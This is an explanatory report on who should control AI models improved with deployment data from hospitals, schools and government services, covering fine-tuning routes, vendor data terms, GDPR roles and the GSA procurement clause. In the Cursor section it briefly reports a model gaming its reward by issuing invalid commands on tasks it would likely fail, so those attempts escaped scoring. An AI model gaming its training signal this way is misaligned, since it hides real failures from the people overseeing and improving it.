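# Who should govern AI models that keep learning from the public services that use them

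## How a deployed model learns from the public, and what there is to govern

Hospitals use AI models to draft clinical notes, schools use them as tutors, and government offices use them to sort letters and answer questions about tax and benefits. Most of these institutions buy their models instead of building them. A running service produces a record of what people asked, what the model answered, how people rated the answer and what staff corrected. This record, called deployment data, can be used for further training. The resulting model, called the improved model, gets some of its ability from the people who used the service. Who should control the improved model is an open question in law and in public purchasing.

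A language model computes its answers from a set of numbers called weights, which change during training but not during ordinary use. Microsoft, which hosts models for organisations in its cloud, describes them as stateless, meaning that the model retains no questions or answers after it replies. A service learns from the public only if somebody either collects records of these exchanges, selects some of them and trains the model on them, or edits the text that the model receives with each question.

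Four parties are involved when a deployed model learns from the public. Citizens (patients, pupils, people claiming a benefit) supply the questions and many of the reactions. The public body, which may be a hospital, a school authority, a council or a ministry, chooses the service and is accountable for it, and its staff supply most of the expert corrections. A product vendor sells the tool. The developer of the base model, the general model on which the tool is built, is often a different company. For example, Cursor, which sells a code editor with AI built in, makes its Composer 2.5 model from Kimi K2.5, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot. Sometimes one party fills two of these roles. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* describes Consult, a tool for sorting responses to public consultations that the British government built in-house on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which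 makes the public body its own product vendor. Privacy International, a campaign group, also complains that governments disclose too little about whether the personal data in such services is fed back into models.

### The routes from use to a changed system

The simplest method is to pick good conversations from the logs and fine-tune on them, which means training the existing model further on a small set of examples. Choosing the conversations is the hardest part. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) built a small assistant that worked through 30 tasks a day for a simulated user and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. Training changed only an adapter, a small, removable set of weights added to the frozen base model. Kongsilp compared several judges, including the model itself and a separate model that read the user's reaction. In one experiment, the simulated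 user could see the conversation but not whether the task had been completed. The separate judge read the reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it passed on for training were failures for which the user had said thank you. The models were very small and the users were simulated, so the figure will not carry over to a large public service. But a person who asks a chatbot about a benefit is in much the same position, and may not learn that the answer was wrong until a decision letter arrives weeks later.

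Large services cannot read all their users' reactions, so they predict them. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on improving conversational models in production, describes small classifiers that estimate whether a user will give a thumbs up or keep chatting. The developers tried a range of such signals and used only these two to choose which of the model's candidate answers to train on.

Ratings can also steer training more directly through a reward model, a second model that learns to predict how people will rate an answer and then scores the first model's attempts. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did this at Meta with the heart emoji that users of its chatbot can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies get one, so the researchers assembled a million examples in which they raised the share with hearts to 10%. They then trained a classifier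 to estimate the probability of a heart from the conversation so far and the reply. During the next round of training, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each prompt, this classifier and other reward models scored them, and the best reply was used to update the chatbot's weights. A penalty kept the weights close to their starting values. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version with the most emphasis on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, but its scores for helpfulness and safety fell somewhat.

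Corrections carry more information than ratings because they contain the answer the person wanted. When a clinician edits a draft note, the model can train on the edited version as the right output for that patient. Care providers already train their own models this way. *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (2025) reports that Included Health, a telehealth provider, fine-tuned a model on 130,000 notes that its own software had drafted, each paired with the clinician's edited version.

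A model that trains on clinicians' edits to its drafts can learn to write things it has no evidence for. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) examined 30,000 de-identified patient encounters from a commercial note-drafting product in the United States and estimated that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's input could not support, such as a lab result the clinician had seen or a conversation they remembered. The researchers then simulated edits on hospital records from a public dataset and fine-tuned three small open models on them. Training on the raw edits brought the summaries closer to what clinicians write, but one model's accuracy fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale. Reversing the unsupported edits before training kept much of the gain with little or no loss of accuracy. Another AI model identified the unsupported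 edits, and it agreed with clinicians in roughly three cases out of four. So even when doctors make the corrections, someone else chooses the filter that determines which ones the model learns from.

The last route does not change the weights. Most deployed systems add a system prompt, which is a standing set of instructions, to the user's question, and often add passages that a search step has picked from a document store as relevant. Microsoft says its own service retrieves data from a source the customer has connected and adds it to the prompt, which the model then uses to answer. If a hundred residents ask about a form that the documents do not mention, an official can write the missing page, and the service will have learned something from the public without any training.

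### A local copy or a shared model

Wherever training does take place, the result has the same form:

new weights = old weights + a change computed from deployment data

How training changes the model depends on the starting weights, the data someone selected, and the rule that scores answers as better or worse. These may come from three different parties. The base model's developer made the starting weights, the public and the staff produced the data, and whoever runs the training job sets the rule.

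A local copy is trained on one public body's data, and only that body uses the new weights. Pooled learning computes one change from many customers' data and gives them all the same new model. Training runs in many small steps, each starting from weights that earlier steps have changed, so a pooled change does not divide into a separate share for each customer. This is why unlearning, or removing the influence of particular data later, is difficult. The two arrangements also call for different data. Jeong and colleagues treated edits that reflected one clinician's habits, such as using bullet points instead of prose, as noise for a general model and filtered them out. A hospital that wanted a model to write in its house style would keep some of those edits.

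Vendors promise customers largely exclusive use of their local copies. Microsoft states that a fine-tuned model is available only to the customer whose data went into it and that the customer can delete it at any time. OpenAI tells its business, health care and education customers that custom models are "yours alone to use". But a copy on someone else's servers depends on the host. Microsoft evaluates fine-tuned models for harmful responses and records each as deployable or not deployable. OpenAI is closing self-serve fine-tuning. Existing customers can start no new jobs from January 6, 2027, and a fine-tuned model shuts down when its base model does. For versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, that date is January 14, 2027, three months after OpenAI gave notice. Microsoft lists March 31, 2027 as the end date for fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on its own service. Tessl reported that OpenAI told developers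 newer base models follow instructions well enough to make much fine-tuning unnecessary. That may well be true, and it would leave such customers with prompts and documents as their main tools. A body that runs an open model on its own machines does not face these dates, but it has to provide the machines and the staff to maintain them.

Pooled learning is more common in consumer products. Since April 24, 2026, GitHub, the Microsoft-owned platform for storing and sharing code, has trained its Copilot coding assistant on the interactions of individual subscribers who do not opt out. The data includes their prompts, the suggestions they accepted or modified, the surrounding code, file names and thumbs up or down ratings. Customers on business and enterprise plans are excluded. OpenAI draws the same distinction, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. It may train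 on individual users' conversations unless they opt out, but it trains on business data only if the organisation opts in. If an individual who has opted out clicks thumbs up or down, OpenAI may still use the whole conversation for training.

Under these default terms, a public body that buys a business plan contributes nothing to the shared model unless it agrees to. Its data could still reach the model through permissions it signs or staff who use personal accounts. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* addresses the second risk by allowing Copilot on institutional code only through licences the university manages, unless the user has switched training off and has written approval.

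### A working loop: Cursor

We have to look to programming for a loop that runs continuously and has published figures. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains on its customers' reactions using reinforcement learning (RL), or training by reward. Cursor used the method first on Tab, its code-completion model, which proposes code that the programmer can accept or ignore, and then on Composer, a model that edits code on request.

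Each cycle begins with customers using the current version of the model. Software in Cursor's editor turns their responses into signals, such as whether an edit stays in the code or the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from these interactions, converts the signals into rewards, uses them to update all the model's weights, and runs the new version through a set of tests. If it passes, Cursor releases it to customers and the next cycle starts. Each cycle takes about five hours. In a live comparison on Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster.

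Those gains are small, but a loop like this can repeat several times a day. A council that tested its chatbot in the morning could be running a different model by the evening, so a single approval at purchase would cover very few of the versions residents later used.

Cursor's engineers also had to repair the scoring rule repeatedly. At first they discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command. Composer then learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts never counted against it. The engineers began counting them as failures. GitHub had a milder version of the problem with its completion model. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, focusing heavily on how often programmers accepted suggestions could favour many short, simple ones, and the company added measures of how much of the suggested code people kept.

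### One wrong answer and four ways to repair it

An invented example shows what the choice of route means for a public body. A city runs a benefits chatbot bought from a vendor that built it on another company's base model. A resident asks whether a student with a part-time job can claim the city's rent supplement. The chatbot says no, but the council opened the supplement to working students in September. A caseworker notices the mistake and writes the correct answer in the log.

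The city could repair the document store by replacing the old eligibility page, which doesn't require sending any resident's words anywhere. The next student who asks would then get an answer drawn from the new page.

The city could instead add to the system prompt that working students qualify and that doubtful cases go to a caseworker. This is also quick if the contract gives the city access to the prompt. But after a few years of such additions, the prompt may be long and contradict itself.

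Local fine-tuning suits faults that appear in many answers, such as replying in legal language that residents do not understand. The city would train its own copy of the model on a few thousand of its caseworkers' corrected answers. Fine-tuning is a poor tool for the student's question because the rule would be stored in the model's weights, with no source page to consult, and the city would have to retrain whenever the council changed the rule.

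Or the vendor could use the caseworker's correction, along with those from its other customers, to update the model they all share. Every city benefits if the model learns to check the date of a rule before answering. But if it learns that working students can claim rent supplements, the chatbot may start giving wrong answers in another city where they can't.

| Repair | Who decides what the chatbot will answer | Who else receives the change | Who can reverse it |
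|---|---|---|---|
| New document | City staff | Nobody | The city |
| New line in the prompt | Whoever may edit the prompt, the city or the product vendor | Nobody | Whoever may edit the prompt |
| Local fine-tuning | The city, through its choice of examples, if the host agrees to deploy the copy | Nobody, as long as the contract keeps the copy exclusive | The city, by deleting the copy; the host can also end it by retiring the base model |
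| Vendor's shared model | The vendor | All the vendor's customers | The vendor |

The city has less control with each row down the table, but it can correct deeper faults in the model. In the bottom row, it also benefits from what the model has learned from other cities' residents.

### Behaviour, access and alignment choices

"Control of the model" can mean several things, and a party may have one without the others. Control over behaviour covers what the model does in use, including whether it gets the rent rule right, how often it refers people to a caseworker, which version is running and whether the city can restore the previous one. Control over access covers who may run, copy or sell the improved model, and at what price.

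Alignment choices are decisions about what a model is trained or told to value, refuse, prioritise and say. Han and colleagues report theirs in unusually concrete terms. All their versions gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. People at Meta chose those weights. They also chose hearts as the thing to predict, partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to be active again in their second week. That is a sensible reason for a consumer product, but a benefits office might prefer that residents get the right answer and never have to come back.

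The city with its local copy has exclusive access to the model, but the developer made most of the alignment choices before the city became involved. Customers of Cursor influence the behaviour of Cursor's model whenever they keep or discard an edit, but only the company sets the reward.

### Controller and processor

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines on the two roles allow a processor some discretion over technical means. But a processor that starts setting its own purposes breaches the regulation and becomes a controller for that use.

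Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, applied this to fine-tuning in a June 2026 report, after a pilot project with the AI company Eggsplain. In its view, responsibility depends mainly on whose purpose the use of the data serves. *Who is responsible for personal data when an AI model is fine-tuned?* (2026), an account of the report by the Swedish law firm Fylgia, describes three cases. A vendor that fine-tunes on its own initiative to improve its product is probably a controller and needs its own lawful basis. If it fine-tunes on one customer's instructions and for that customer's purposes, the customer is generally the controller and the vendor the processor. If they decide together why and how to use the data, they may be joint controllers. The labels in the contract do not determine these roles, and one company can be a processor when it runs the service and a controller when it trains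 on the same records. The French regulator, CNIL, takes a similar approach in *Determining the legal qualification of AI system providers*, and the *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* from the British regulator, ICO, also starts from the different organisations and purposes along the supply chain.

In the invented city, the council would therefore be the controller when the vendor fine-tunes the city's own copy on the council's instructions. In a real project with Swedish municipalities, IMY similarly thought it likely that each municipality was the controller and the AI supplier, Atea, a processor. If the vendor instead trained its shared model on the caseworker's log to sell a better product, it would probably be a controller for that training. American law makes a similar distinction. *Can processors use data to train AI, improve products*, from the privacy professionals' association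 IAPP, warns that a customer who lets a vendor use personal data for the vendor's own purposes undermines the vendor's status as a processor, and that the customer may first have to get specific consent from the people concerned.

The legal roles of controller and processor concern personal data. A controller does not necessarily control the model, and neither role settles who may run, sell or retrain the resulting weights. The roles also stop applying once the data no longer counts as personal, so a contract clause that lets the vendor anonymise records and keep them is more important than it may seem.

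### Five candidates

The vendor could keep control of the improved model, under its own terms of service and safety policies. The public body could take control through its purchase contract, which would specify what the vendor may train on and what happens to the resulting model. The people whose words were used in training could each decide through tiered consent, with separate permissions for running the service, improving it and building commercial products. Trustees could decide on their behalf collectively, through a data trust that places the trustees under a legal duty to them. Or control could pass to the public at large, through licences that tie the use of data and models to public-interest conditions, or through models that public institutions own and run.

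## The case for leaving control with the vendor

Vendors made their case most fully in 2026, when the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing contracts for the US federal government, drafted a clause on language models. The drafts gave the government ownership of its data and of "custom developments", the procurement term for changes made to an AI system specifically for the government, including fine-tuned models. They also barred contractors from using government data to improve models for anyone else. Seventy-nine parties had commented on the revised draft by August 3. Most contractors' groups wanted GSA to rewrite it, while Palantir, which sells data-analysis software, wanted GSA to drop it, according to Washington Technology's *Palantir calls on GSA to withdraw draft AI acquisition rule* (2026).

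### One product for everyone

The many customers of a commercial language model share its machines, terms and updates. TechNet, an association of technology companies, warned in its *Comments on Proposed GSAR Clause 552.239-7001* (2026) that the clause's first draft would make contractors maintain "a parallel, government-only product". Contractors would then have to apply every repair and security fix to two products. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, expected the government's version to fall behind. A vendor that wanted to keep its main product free of ownership claims might build a separate one for the government and update it less often.

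A small public body, such as a town with forty caseworkers, cannot pay for its own branch of a large model. If it fine-tunes a copy, that copy stays on last year's base model while everyone else moves to this year's. Adapters reduce the cost, since a vendor can run one base model for all its customers and load a different adapter for each. But somebody still has to retrain and retest the adapter whenever the base model changes.

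### Learning from all customers at once

The best argument for pooled learning is that a vendor can spot faults that a single public body might miss. Suppose a benefits chatbot misreads one unusual kind of tenancy agreement. A town might see the fault twice a year and never notice a pattern. A vendor with 300 such towns would see it more than ten times a week and could correct it for all of them, including towns where nobody has asked about such an agreement yet. Pooling especially helps small public bodies, which have few corrections of their own to train on.

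The Business Software Alliance told GSA that "feedback rarely benefits only one customer". It gave the example of a fraud-detection feature that a vendor improves for customers worldwide and adjusts slightly for a government customer, and argued that the vendor should remain free to sell the improvement to everyone. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government suppliers, described a contractor whose monitoring software finds a defect during government work. It said in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that the draft clause would bar the contractor from using that finding to repair its commercial product.

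The draft restricted feedback only where it contained government data, so the Coalition's example held only if a crash report counted as such data. It might well have counted, because GSA included logs and metadata unless they held no trace of government use. The final clause partly addresses the objection. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), GSA excluded technical system-level information from the definition of outputs and added a test of whether usage records reveal how the government works. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar who had proposed a similar test, told the reporter K. Sophie Will that it "helps clarify the line" (*'Hallelujah'*, 2026).

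But vendors had asked for much more than crash reports. The Business Software Alliance wanted its members to be allowed to use the questions and answers themselves to improve their services, as long as this did not identify the government or disclose its confidential information. The Coalition wanted to use aggregated, de-identified feedback unless a customer explicitly opted out.

OpenAI and GitHub already leave business customers' data out of training by default, and both still run a shared product. A vendor can therefore keep the savings of one model for everyone without learning from everyone's data. It gives up the improvement that data would bring, but there is little evidence on how large that would be. Cursor's measured gains from learning from its users were small, and those users are programmers, who find out much sooner than benefit claimants whether an answer was good.

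### Who knows the model, and who answers for it

The developer chose the training data, runs the tests and sees how the model fails across all its customers. A buyer who alters the model without that knowledge may weaken its refusals or bring back a fault the developer fixed. The Coalition, most of whose members build on other companies' models, told GSA that accuracy and neutrality depend largely on the base model's weights and training data, which its members cannot change.

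The Business Software Alliance added two more practical reasons. Vendors use logs to detect attacks, so treating every log as government property could slow them down. And a vendor needs to be able to cut off a customer who misuses the model, which an "irrevocable" licence might prevent. (Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon also concerns how far a vendor may limit the government's use of a model.)

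Vendors disagree about which of them should be responsible for the result. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, quotes Palantir as calling it "irrational and contrary to established procurement law" to hold a platform provider responsible for another company's model. Nvidia, which makes AI chips and publishes open models, objected that the draft would put duties on publishers who might never receive any government data, "the opposite of the safeguarding outcome GSA intends". Microsoft shared the concern about third-party and open models.

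Both companies were applying a reasonable rule, that a company should answer for what it controls. But the rule leaves many public bodies with a contractor that controls fairly little. The Coalition said that a contractor using someone else's model "has no contractual leverage to compel advance notice" of changes, and often learns of them only if the developer publishes release notes. It described the major developers' terms as "standardized, non-negotiable". In the invented city, leaving control with the product vendor would therefore mean leaving much of it with the developer of the base model, with which the city may have no contract.

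### What ownership claims do to suppliers

Ownership claims could hurt a small company far more than a large one. If a start-up's only product is an adapter that makes an open model good at answering benefits questions, and the first city to pay for the adapter owns it exclusively, the start-up has nothing to sell to a second city. A large developer in the same position would lose one adapter but keep its base model, other products and other customers.

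GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh*, a market analysis of the clause's first draft, warned that small businesses that rely on government data to train and improve their tools might no longer be able to use it. TechNet likewise said the clause was most likely to deter "nascent and emerging AI providers", who are least able to depart from their standard terms.

The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small and medium-sized software firms, objected mainly to the cost of compliance, including the cost of reporting changes that software companies make many times a day. It says its typical member has fewer than ten developers, no compliance staff and no in-house lawyer. For comparison, it cited industry estimates of $250,000 to several million dollars for FedRAMP authorisation, the federal security approval for cloud services. It welcomed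 the revised draft's provision that companies keep ownership of weights they had developed before and independently of a government contract.

The Professional Services Council, another contractors' association, also welcomed that change. In the *PSC Statement on GSA AI Clause Comments* (2026), Jim Carroll praised GSA for "protecting contractor IP ownership of underlying models". The council still wanted narrower government rights over data and intellectual property, according to its *PSC Comments on GSA's Revised Draft GSAR Clause on LLM Data Safeguarding* (2026). By August, both groups accepted that contractors' ownership of the base model was protected. The remaining argument was largely about what a contractor adds to the model, or learns, while working for the government.

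Some companies threatened to sell elsewhere. Palantir expected agencies to buy its most valuable AI products through contracts outside GSA. The trade association NetChoice warned in its *Comments for the Record Cautioning the GSA Against Onerous AI Procurement Rules* that leading AI providers might leave the federal market and that taxpayers would pay more for worse services. GSA made the final clause mandatory for new contracts on October 19, 2026, so it is too early to tell whether suppliers will leave.

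### The vendors' default terms

A public body that does not negotiate gets the vendor's standard terms, which vary with the type of account. The table sets out the terms of three developers. The entries for Anthropic and Google, and the OpenAI entries on retention and staff access, describe the terms as of late 2025.

| Account | Training on conversations | Retention | Review by staff |
|---|---|---|---|
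| OpenAI, individual | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Authorised staff and contractors, for abuse, support, legal matters and model improvement |
| OpenAI, business and education | Only if the organisation opts in | Usually up to 30 days for logs from the programming interface; administrators can set a period for large chat workspaces | Authorised staff, for incidents, abuse and legal demands |
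| Anthropic, individual | Yes, if the user's training setting is on | Up to five years with the setting on, 30 days with it off | Limited staff, for enforcing safety rules or where the user sends feedback |
| Anthropic, work, education and government | Not by default | Usually 30 days for logs from the programming interface | Limited staff, for enforcing safety rules or where the customer agrees |
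| Google Gemini, individual | Yes, while the user lets Google save activity | 18 months by default; up to three years for conversations that reviewers have seen | Reviewers read a sample |
| Google Workspace, business and education | Only with permission | The administrator sets the period | Only with permission |

Anthropic separately promises customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, while OpenAI gave three months' notice for its fine-tuned models. A hospital that has spent six months checking a model's discharge letters could need longer than either notice period to check a replacement.

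Vendors' data terms differ more between account types than between companies. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues at Stanford, 2025) examined the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies appeared to train on consumer users' chats by default, and four appeared to include children's chats in that training. Some kept chats indefinitely. The study also found that the policies often left out essential information. Because it relied on published documents, it could not establish how each company handled data in practice. Its findings do not cover business accounts, but they do apply when a nurse or a teacher uses a personal account for work.

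Until August 2025, Anthropic did not generally train on consumer conversations unless a user submitted feedback or a safety check flagged the conversation. That month it announced that it would ask each user whether to allow training, with the setting on by default. For users who left it on, Anthropic extended data retention from 30 days to five years. Existing users had to choose that autumn to keep using the service. The change did not apply to work, education or government accounts, or to API customers.

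### Changing the terms, and leaving

Anthropic and GitHub extended training to individual users' data within about eight months of each other, and both excluded business customers. A defender of vendor control could fairly cite this as a sign that vendors keep their promises to institutions, which bring in a lot of money and can afford lawyers. But vendors can rewrite their own terms, and a public body is protected from a change only while its contract fixes the old wording. The two associations' requests to GSA suggest how some vendors would like the terms to change. If a vendor later returned to stricter terms, that might not undo what its models had already learned, because unlearning is so difficult (the Business Software Alliance told GSA it was not technically feasible).

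The usual argument that customers will leave a vendor that treats them badly holds for a public body only if it can take its accumulated corrections, prompts and documents to another supplier that can use them. In July 2026, more than 230 companies, including Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Palantir and Nvidia, signed a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One of their reasons, Will reports, was that such models help users avoid dependence on a single provider, which could cause them to "lose the knowledge and capabilities they build over time". The city would face that risk if its caseworkers spent three years improving a model that only the vendor can run.

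GSA's revised draft would have required contractors to provide tools for moving government data and custom developments to another service. The Coalition accepted the government's interest in portability, but wanted contractors to be able to rely on their existing export tools and charge for anything more. These are ordinary commercial requests, and someone has to pay for the work. But they would also make leaving more expensive, which would weaken the market pressure that is supposed to make vendors behave well.

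### Safety without ownership

Responsibility for safety justifies some powers. A developer that has to answer for a model needs to test new versions, repair security holes, refuse to host a dangerous fine-tuned copy and suspend a customer who misuses the service. It needs access to some logs for this work, but it does not need the right to sell what it learned from one city's caseworkers to another city. The Business Software Alliance's list of desired uses includes security, abuse prevention and troubleshooting as well as developing and improving products, and a contract could easily allow the first three and leave out the last two.

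Vendors also asked for less of the responsibility that is supposed to justify their control. The Coalition wanted "commercially reasonable efforts" instead of an absolute duty of truthfulness, and wanted contractors to be liable only for problems their own conduct had caused. Language models make mistakes too often for an absolute duty to have been workable. But under the Coalition's terms, a public body would bear more of the cost of the model's errors, which strengthens its claim to a say in how the model changes.

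The Coalition offered a compromise on ownership. The government would get unlimited rights to use, modify, copy and pass on custom developments, and the contractor would keep the right to use them for any purpose without asking permission. A city could then move its fine-tuned weights to another host, if the base model's licence allowed it, and the start-up could sell its adapter to other cities. But the city could not stop the start-up from reusing what the model had learned from its residents.

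## The case for control by the public body, through its contract

A city council answers to the people whose questions could train its chatbot. They can vote the council out and appeal a wrong benefits decision. The council pays for the service with their taxes and holds records they had to provide to get help. A vendor has no comparable duty to them. So the council should decide what happens to a model improved with those records, and it can secure that power in the purchase contract before training starts.

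David Strain, who chairs the board of science of the British Medical Association, which represents doctors, makes this case for Britain's National Health Service (NHS) in *AI, private platforms, and the risk to NHS data sovereignty* (2026). Strain argues that a health service must keep control of its data, including whatever AI systems derive from patients' care, though it need not own every server or write every algorithm. Otherwise, the NHS would become a "data provider to platforms it does not control". Strain expects this dependence to build up slowly, as contracts lengthen, staff arrange their work around one product and the service loses the skills to do without it.

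The essay is mainly about a platform that joins up hospital records. With a language model, the contract has to cover the model's weights as well as the data. The weights contain what the model learned from the records, and they are on the vendor's machines, so a hospital can hold every record and still depend on its vendor.

Strain also cites an estimate that better use of NHS data could generate up to £10 billion a year, and credits it to work by Boston Consulting Group for NHSX, then the health service's technology unit. The accountancy firm EY had reached almost the same total in 2019, valuing a well-organised NHS dataset at up to £5 billion a year and the benefits to patients at about £4.6 billion. These estimates of the data's potential value cover far more than language models. They are a good reason to use the data, but weaker evidence about who should own the result, since patients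 could also get better care from a model that a vendor controls.

A contract can't override the law of the vendor's home country. Strain points out that American authorities can require US-based companies to hand over data stored in Britain or elsewhere in Europe. The US government wants protection from the same risk, and in 2026 it drafted a preference for language models whose operators no foreign government can force to disclose US government data. Few other countries have enough domestic suppliers to insist on that.

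### Three versions of a federal clause

GSA's clause 552.239-7001 is the fullest example of a government writing this kind of control into its contracts. GSA published a draft in March 2026 and a revision in June, then issued the clause at the end of September as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. The clause remains policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it a formal regulation (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contracting officers, the officials who sign contracts for the government, may also add it to existing contracts.

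GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government full ownership of its data and of custom developments. The data included everything that went into the system, such as prompts and documents, and nearly everything that came out, such as logs. It also included any anonymised or synthetic data, so a contractor could not keep the data by removing the names.

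Under the draft, the contractor kept the base model but had to reserve custom developments for the government's exclusive use and treat them as confidential. It could use them for another customer only with a contracting officer's written permission. The draft defined "Government" as any body entitled to buy through GSA, so one agency's fine-tuned model might have been available to others.

The contractor also had to keep government data "logically segregated" from other customers' data. The two could share machines if measures such as access controls and encryption kept them apart. Allowing shared machines makes the clause easier to reconcile with a shared commercial product.

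| Point | March draft | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The government owns its data and custom developments; the contractor keeps the base model | June kept this and protected the contractor's own reference material; the issued clause widened that protection |
| Training | The contractor may not use government data to train or improve models | June kept the ban and added bans on selling the data or passing it to unauthorised parties |
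| Segregation | Government data stays separate from other customers' data | June kept this |
| Portability | The contractor provides tools to export data in open formats | June extended the tools to custom developments |
| Notice of changes | 30 days before a planned change of AI system or supplier; within 7 days of finding that a change has made the model materially worse | June added immediate notice of emergency changes; the issued clause kept the 7-day rule |
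| Trial of a successor | Reasonable efforts to give 30 days' access for major versions and 15 for minor ones | The issued clause kept these periods |
| Deletion | At the end of the contract, unless the government directs otherwise in writing | The issued clause names fine-tuned weights among the things to delete |

Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the March version of the clause licensed the government to use the model for "any lawful Government purpose", while the June revision licensed it only for the work defined in the contract. The revision also spared contractors from disclosing source code, model weights or trade secrets, and exempted language models built into common products such as word processors. GSA partly reversed that exemption in the issued clause, which expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools.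 Under the June exemption, a resident's letter might have lost the clause's protection if a caseworker pasted it into a word processor's AI assistant.

The rules on who could look at government data also tightened in June. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) lists the controls, which included automated processing without human review of the content and audit logs that did not capture the data itself. These rules would protect residents' privacy, but they would also restrict how vendors prepare training data. Jeong and colleagues found that clinicians' edits need filtering before a model learns from them, and a vendor whose staff cannot read the edits would have to leave the filtering to software or the customer. A public body that wants control of its model may therefore have to choose the training examples itself.

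The clause has to cover companies that never signed the contract. In March, GSA made the contractor responsible for every company that provided, operated or licensed the AI system. In June, it wrote separate terms for developers, operators, integrators and service providers. The issued clause applies to subcontractors that handle government data, much as Nvidia had asked: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." That limit is sensible for confidentiality, but a developer that supplies weights to a contractor and never sees the data can still decide when to stop supporting the model.

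According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the issued clause takes precedence over a vendor's conflicting terms of service, including terms that users accept by clicking. A vendor therefore cannot escape the clause by rewriting its standard terms. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, said that the issued version "establishes a stronger foundation for safeguarding government data".

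### Fine-tuning: banned, owned and deleted

Some rules in the March draft fit together awkwardly. Its first example of a prohibited use of government data was "training, fine-tuning, or otherwise improving" a language model, including models run by third parties. Yet the draft also classed models that a contractor had fine-tuned for the government as custom developments, gave the government ownership of them, and required the contractor to delete them when the contract ended.

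The rules are consistent if the ban is only a default. Under the draft, a contractor could use government data to perform "the specific requirements of this contract", or for any other purpose that a contracting officer authorised in writing. The parties could also agree to change the data rules in an individual order. If an agency ordered a fine-tuned model, the training would be one of the contract's requirements, and the model would belong to the government. The ban would not apply if a contractor fine-tuned a model for an agency on examples that contained no government data.

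But the draft did not state which rule prevailed, and a cautious contractor would have wanted written permission first. The June revision removed the option to change the rules for individual orders. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, conclude that any adjustment would have needed the contracting officer's written authorisation.

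Deletion is also a default that the government can change. Under the March draft, the contractor had to delete government data and custom developments from all its systems, along with every copy, backup and derivative, and certify in writing that it had done so. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, quotes the issued version, which spells out that this includes "fine-tuned model weights, embeddings, indexes, and caches". (Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent passages of text, and a search step uses them to find relevant documents.)

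Deleting models by default makes sense because a fine-tuned model can sometimes reproduce passages from its training examples, so a copy left on a former vendor's servers may expose residents' information. But an agency that does nothing will lose a model it owns. It has to authorize the training in writing and then, before the contract ends, give a second written instruction to save the model. The second instruction could easily be missed because it is due years later, when the officials who ordered the model may have left.

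### Notice of changes, and time to test them

Under the issued clause, a contractor has seven days to notify the government after it identifies a change that materially worsens the model's accuracy, bias or safeguards. The notice therefore comes after the change. Cursor's training loop can produce a new version of its model every five hours, so a contractor working at that pace could release more than thirty versions between finding a fault and reporting it.

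The June draft also required thirty days' notice before any planned material change to a model. A strict reading of "material" would make continuous training on public use almost impossible, while a loose one might not cover it at all, because many small updates can add up to a large change without any of them being material. To catch this, a public body would need to compare the current model with the version it originally approved, as well as with the previous version.

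When a contractor replaces a model, it must use reasonable efforts to let the government try the successor while the old model is still running. Zava, who writes about managing technology, stresses that "reasonable efforts" is not a guarantee. The requirement is weaker when another company controls the retirement date, because the contractor must then pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor once it becomes available.

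For example, on September 30, 2026, Anthropic told developers that one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on November 30, 61 days later. A contractor that used all five business days would have left its customer with 54 days. OpenAI had also scheduled its Evals dashboard, a tool for testing models, to shut down on November 30, so a team that relied on it would have had to rebuild its tests in that time.

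### Guidance and model clauses elsewhere

GSA was putting into contract terms a policy from memorandum M-25-22, which the Office of Management and Budget, the overseer of federal agencies, had issued in April 2025. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* links GSA's March draft to the memorandum. The memorandum tells agencies to prohibit vendors from training publicly or commercially available models on non-public agency data without the agency's explicit consent. This ban doesn't cover an agency's private fine-tuned copy, so the memorandum avoids the contradiction in GSA's draft. It also tells agencies to guard against lock-in through terms on the portability of data and models, but leaves them to write those terms.

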